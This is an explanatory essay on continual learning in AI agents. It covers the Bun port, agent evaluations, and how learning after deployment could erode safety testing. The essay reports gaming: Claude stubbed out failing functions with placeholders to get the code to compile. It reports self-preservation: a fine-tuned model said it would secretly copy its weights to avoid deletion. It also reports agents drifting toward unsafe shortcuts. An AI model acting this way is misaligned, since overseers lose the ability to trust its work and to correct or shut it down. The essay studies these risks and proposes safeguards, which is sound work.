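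A fault in the harness reset the data-shift agent's session 14 times and the personas agent's five times, losing context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets affected the results much, since the two papers were equally bad despite the different numbers of resets. Their rerun of the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex is better evidence, because most of the same failures recurred. However, Sol found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Sol also spent its whole budget in just over two days, while both Opus agents left more than half of theirs unspent.

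The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These points limit how far the grades generalise, though they don't make the grades look wrong.

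Each agent worked on only one project, so the main runs can't show whether experience with one project would have helped with another. Two smaller pieces of evidence address that question more directly. After some pilot runs, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the full log and asked it to change the harness to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single case, which didn't fix the main problems. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were no better at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes. Both results suggest that models still have trouble turning a record of failure into a better strategy.

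### The Bun port

One of the most impressive long jobs so far is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May. The result passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

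Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral source. He reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this.

Much of what looks like learning in this project came from Sumner. Before the translation began, he and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for the other copies of Claude. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the output and had Claude change the process when something went wrong.

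Two minutes into the full run, for instance, copies of Claude began undoing each other's work with commands that reset shared files. Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands. Later, while trying to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

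These episodes follow the cycle by which an agent learns from notes. Claude acted, wrote down the rules and followed them in later sessions, but Sumner did the hardest part, which was noticing that separate mistakes had a common cause and deciding what the rule should be. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had nobody in that role, and they kept revising papers that needed a new approach.

Most of the remaining help came from the tests. They make nearly 1.4 million checks on one platform, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked on the Rust version without modification. An agent could see from each failure exactly where to look. After the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The compiler had earlier produced a similar list of about 16,000 errors. An agent that can fix each item can work through such a list without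 getting better at the work.

The mistakes that survived show how much the work depended on this feedback. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check also performed a necessary action. Rust leaves checks of that kind out of the version that users get, so the action disappeared too, although the code still worked in the developers' version. Copies of Claude reviewed each change and caught other bugs before the merge, but neither they nor the tests caught these.

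The port is therefore strong evidence of ability and of how well agents use precise feedback. It provides little evidence about whether Claude would handle a second port better. Testing this would require running another translation twice, once with the guide and rules from Bun and once without them.

### Interventions at OpenAI

Most work doesn't come with extensive ready-made checks, so people supply the feedback. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents used by the company's own researchers. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

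The figure shows that agents need steering on longer work, but people intervene for different reasons. A researcher might supply a fact the agent couldn't have known, correct a mistake or change her mind about what she wants. Only the first two give the agent something to learn, and it has failed to learn if she has to step in for the same reason next week, which was Patel's complaint about his podcast tools.

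OpenAI also reports that researchers now ask fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours. Colleagues say that agents are very good at solving problems with the company's internal systems, which takes knowledge specific to OpenAI. The agents may read internal code and documents afresh each time, use saved notes, or have learned some of this knowledge in training, and the drop in questions is consistent with all three.

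### Separating learning from everything else

A rising success rate in real work has at least four possible causes, and all four can occur in the same six months. The agent may have kept useful lessons, the developer may have released a better model, the harness may have improved, or people may have become better at giving instructions and spotting errors.

Suppose a firm's invoicing agent goes from 60% of invoices right in January to 80% in July. Over that time the firm has switched to a new model and the agent has built up a file of notes. Running both models on the same invoices, with and without the file, might give:

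| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 60% | 66% |
| July's model | 76% | 80% |

The notes would then account for only 4 to 6 of the 20 points, and the new model for the rest. Testing an old and a new harness as well would double the number of runs to eight. The firm would also have to check who wrote the notes. If the clerk typed in the useful lines herself, those points come from what she learned, which the agent only applied.

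In *Continual AutoResearch*, Qin and colleagues could make part of this comparison because they ran the same projects with and without earlier experience. A company rarely does the same job twice and may no longer have access to the old model, but it could record every correction its staff make and the reason for it. If people keep correcting new kinds of mistake while the old ones don't return, something in the system is retaining lessons. If the clerk has to explain the cost code again every Monday, the system isn't retaining that lesson, even if the agent gets many invoices right by Friday.

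## Consequences for agents that act over long periods

Giving an agent the same correction every Monday takes little time at first, but the time adds up over two years. If the agent retains what it learns, it avoids this problem but gradually becomes a different system from the one its developer tested.

### What repeated mistakes add up to

Suppose an agent meets the same kind of problem 100 times and gets it wrong 5% of the time. If it never learns, its expected number of errors is 5. Now suppose its error rate is 5% divided by the number of encounters so far, so that it falls to 2.5% on the second encounter and 0.05% on the hundredth. The expected number of errors is then

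$$\sum_{n=1}^{100}\frac{0.05}{n} \approx 0.05 \times 5.19 \approx 0.26.$$

Over 1,000 encounters, the totals are 50 and 0.37.

The second agent is implausibly good because it improves after every encounter, even when it makes no mistake. An agent that learns only from its mistakes, and never repeats one, has a 99% chance of making the mistake once in 100 encounters, so its expected total is 0.99 errors.

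Even this agent depends on three assumptions. The errors must share a cause that comes back, the agent must notice them, and it must explain them correctly. The table starts from the agent that never repeats a mistake and breaks one assumption at a time:

| Agent | Expected errors in 100 encounters |
|---|---|
| Never learns | 5.0 |
| Never repeats a mistake | 1.0 |
| Same, but half of its errors have causes that never come back | 3.4 |
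| Same, but it notices only one error in five | 3.2 |
| Same, but it draws a wrong lesson from its first error, which doubles its error rate | 9.0 |

The agent in the last row would have performed better if it had learned nothing. ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet would also have performed better without learning when they labelled financial reports without access to the correct answers. For comparison, the best average gain in Continual Learning Bench was about 25%, which would reduce 5 errors to 3.75 if it applied to error counts.

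### Which jobs suffer most

A lack of durable learning matters most when the same agent keeps encountering the same facts, nobody has written them down, and mistakes are serious or found late. Examples include editing for one audience and dealing with a supplier whose bills always need a phone call. The lack of durable learning matters little in one-off jobs, or where a compiler or a set of tests catches each mistake immediately.

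The lack of durable learning also matters less when an agent can consult its old work. *Perspectives on continual learning* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who found in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his old projects, notice a data-cleaning step that had caused trouble two months before, and plan for it. This relied on information in the files, so it wouldn't work where mistakes leave no record.

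Copying could make up for slow individual learning. A developer can load one agent's notes or adapter into 1,000 copies much faster than a clerk could teach 1,000 colleagues. Suppose each copy meets the problem 100 times. Without learning, the copies make 5,000 errors in total. If each learns alone at the rate in the formula above, they make about 259. If they pool their experience after every round of 1,000 encounters, one per copy, they make 50 errors in the first round and about 0.26 in the other 99 rounds combined. Even if an agent needed 20 encounters to learn what a clerk learns from one, this would hardly slow the group, because the copies would have those 20 encounters within the first round.

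Pooling helps only with problems that the copies share, and it also spreads wrong lessons. If the agent in the last row of the table shared its lesson, one copy's mistake would double the error rate of all 1,000 copies.

### What tests before release can tell

Developers test a model before release, both for ability and for safety. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, explain when those tests describe the system that people later use. They write a system's response to an input $x$ as a draw from

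$$p(\,\cdot \mid z, x),$$

where $z$ is the system's internal state, which can include its conversation, saved notes and weights. If $z$ never changes, a test result holds for every user and every date. Fixed weights keep the largest part of $z$ constant, but an agent with a notebook already has a state that no tester saw.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) provides evidence that notes alone can make an agent less safe. In one experiment, the researchers tested coding agents on RedCode-Gen, which checks whether an agent will write harmful code, before and after giving them strategies distilled from earlier work. They report that safety declined as agents accumulated experience. Some agents also began to exploit shortcuts that had previously coincided with high scores. For instance, an invoicing agent might remember that suppliers rated it well whenever it approved a disputed bill, and start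 approving all of them. In one run, safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

Learning that changes a model's weights could also erase the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, through catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that this training is stored in the same weights that later learning changes. Ordinary, well-meant use might be enough to cause harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from many sympathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. An attacker could also steer the learning, for example through a long series of innocent-looking chemistry questions.

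Copies of one tested model would also diverge as they learned from different users, so the developer would ideally test each copy after each update. If 10,000 firms each had an agent that updated nightly, and each test used the roughly 4,000 problems needed to detect a one-point change, the developer would have to grade 40 million answers a night. Pacchiardi and colleagues call testing at every step infeasible for systems that learn separately for each user.

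### How an agent's values could change on the job

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) consider whether an agent's goals could change as well as its skills. Their third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, starts by pointing out that a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, whereas an agent that learns at work trains on whatever its work rewards. Similarly, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. The post also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

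Reflection could also change an agent's goals. An agent that aims to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't be both, and it may respond by ranking one above the other. If it saves that ranking, it would keep applying it in later sessions. Over time it might reinterpret many separate values as cases of one simpler value, as some people do when they move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. This could lead to more concern for animals, or to conclusions that almost everyone would find appalling.

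Shared memories or weight updates could then carry a changed goal from one copy to others. The post cites Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who argues that goals involving long-term influence would spread especially well, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on.

How bad this could get depends on whether the updates are bounded, meaning that the agent can't move arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, and whether people can read them. A short file of invoicing rules is bounded and readable. Updates might be neither if all the weights are trained nightly or if a model edits its own weights, as Qwen3.5-27B did. According to the post, companies will probably avoid releasing agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public if notes are good enough for most office work. But mathematics or cancer research might require such updates, according to the same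 post, and open-source developers would probably release such agents anyway.

Durable learning after release would also weaken the safeguard of leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, because an agent could learn that material later. A user could supply it a piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete set of training files.

Most of this is argument, with little direct evidence so far. In the sequence's survey of safety researchers, 8 of 9 expected that learning agents built on language models would reflect on their goals, but only 3 of 7 expected early, very powerful ones to drift significantly as a result. The sequence describes the survey as low-effort, and answers fell on both sides of the midpoint for 15 of the 18 numerical questions.

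### Teaching a model one new fact

*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* (Juggins, 2026) tested one step of this process, whether learning a morally important fact changes what a model does. The invented fact was that in 2027 a research group called the Machine Cognition Consortium assessed 14 advanced AI agents and concluded that 11 of them were moral persons, with interests that others have to respect.

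Juggins generated 6,903 documents that treated this as true, each about 1,000 tokens long, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on them three times, for about 23 million tokens in total. He then measured the model's belief in eight ways, including a debate in which another model argued against the claim. For comparison, he used a version of the story in which the Consortium had reached the opposite conclusion. The fine-tuned model scored highly for belief in the story it had learned.

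The next test used 50 questions about an AI that had taken bitcoin from its user's wallet and claimed it deserved payment for degrading work. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers that sympathised with the AI from almost nothing to 38%. An unmodified Qwen with a summary of the invented findings in its prompt sympathised even more often. Juggins suspects that the fine-tuned model needed a cue to recall the findings, such as the year or the phrase "long-horizon", and most of the questions didn't contain one.

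Results from longer conversations were mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as an auditor in seven scenarios, with five runs of up to 30 turns each, and Claude Opus 5 graded the transcripts. In an interview about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model behaved very differently from the original. It called itself a moral person, although the invented assessment hadn't covered it, and in one run it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. But it still described disabling a shutdown as illegitimate. Its grade was bad partly because it insisted that the Consortium existed, which the grader counted as fabrication.

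In five of the other scenarios, the two models behaved similarly. In one of these, the model could make unauthorised payments to an AI that complained of unpaid work, and in another it had access to the script that would shut it down. In the last scenario, the fine-tuned model scored badly mostly because it made up tool calls, which probably reflects damage from the fine-tuning rather than a new view of AI welfare.

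The new fact greatly changed how the model talked about AI welfare, but there is little sign that it changed what the model did with tools. Several runs of the original model failed, so many comparisons are between four runs and five. The experiment also lacked a model trained on documents that reached the opposite conclusion, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from the conclusion and how much from reading thousands of documents about whether AIs are persons. Qwen learned everything in one round of training, so the experiment can't show whether small changes would build up over months.

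The prompting result may matter most for current products. It suggests that text in the context window can shift a model's judgements at least as much as fine-tuning does, so fixed weights don't rule out this kind of change. Juggins ran out of time and money before he could test the prompted model in the longer conversations.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) used 1,320 varied texts to show that a model can wrongly apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. The probability the model gave a text's key words before training predicted this effect. According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training on falsehoods also made true and false statements less distinct in a model's internal state. A false line in a notebook is less likely to do such general damage because it doesn't change the weights. Dang and colleagues (2026) found that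 even training on new knowledge can make a model give more false answers, including outside the original task, but that mixing in a little familiar material late in training substantially reduced the problem.

### The case for agents that can change

Fixed weights preserve bad values as reliably as good ones. If a model tends to mislead customers when it is released, every copy keeps that tendency until the developer replaces the model or finds an instruction that suppresses it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could quickly retrain a learning agent after it misbehaves in a new situation, and that retraining might have a more lasting effect than adding an instruction, though it notes that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values well.

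Another advantage of saved text is that people can read it. If the invoicing agent has written "approve disputed bills, suppliers rate this highly", the clerk can find the line and delete it before the agent acts on it again. What an agent chooses to save may also reveal its priorities. An agent that remembers its reasons could better explain an old decision, provided it's honest. One survey respondent suggested adding labelled examples of good and bad behaviour to an agent's memory.

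Readable notes help only if someone reads and understands them. Another respondent warned that there could be too much text for people to review, and that some of it might carry hidden signals. Astra's compressed notes in ARC-AGI-3 mean little to someone who hasn't followed the game. Text is also easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, someone (or the agent itself) could start another agent from them without access to the weights.

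### Comparing the safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to keep testing the agent. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the same ability before an agent learns something, immediately afterwards and again after a later update, and logging every change to its memory. The paper proposes this to measure learning, but developers could use the same schedule to check whether an agent still refuses a fraudulent invoice. If it stops refusing, they can use the log to narrow down which change was responsible.

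*Layered Mutability* (2026) warns that reviewing edits one at a time misses drift that builds up across them. Suppose a firm blocks any update that raises the share of fraudulent invoices its agent approves by more than one percentage point over the previous version. Forty updates that each add half a point would all pass, adding 20 points in total. If the firm instead compared each version with the first one it approved, it would block the third update.

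Keeping old versions of an agent's memory makes it possible to undo a bad update. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends saving old versions of prompts and memories, building tests from past failures, and trying each update on a small part of the real work first, with an automatic return to the old version if something goes wrong. These checks slow down useful updates as well as harmful ones, so the survey suggests strict checks for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read. Returning to an earlier version also discards the good lessons learned since then, unless the memory is text and someone can remove only the bad line. It also doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as paying fraudulent bills.

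Human approval works much better for text than for weights, because a person can judge a sentence about cost codes but not a file of 65,536 numbers. The work is manageable if firms check their own agents' notes. If an agent writes ten notes a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, its supervisor spends a little over three minutes a day. A developer checking the notes of 10,000 such agents would need about 70 full-time reviewers. Supervisors also know things about the firm that the developer doesn't. But they may want the agent to learn the wrong thing, like the student who wants undetectable homework, so their approval is weak protection where the job itself has bad incentives.

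To find problems before they occur, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running copies of a system through long simulations with different users, some of them hostile, and pausing its learning at intervals to test it. The results would train a second system to predict how a deployed agent will change, and a developer could pause or reverse the agent's learning when the predictions looked bad or became unreliable. The researchers admit that this may not work if tiny differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour. Two runs that diverge are enough to show that a system is unpredictable, but developers can't prove that it's safe by collecting well-behaved runs. A shorter simulation would miss an event like the collapse at round 60.

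A developer could avoid much of the problem by keeping the learning agent in-house and releasing only fixed snapshots, each after full testing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a plausible path for the most powerful systems. Customers would then use the same weights that the developer tested, and anything the agent learned at a particular customer's firm would have to stay in notes that the firm's staff can read. The developer's researchers would still work with the version that keeps changing.
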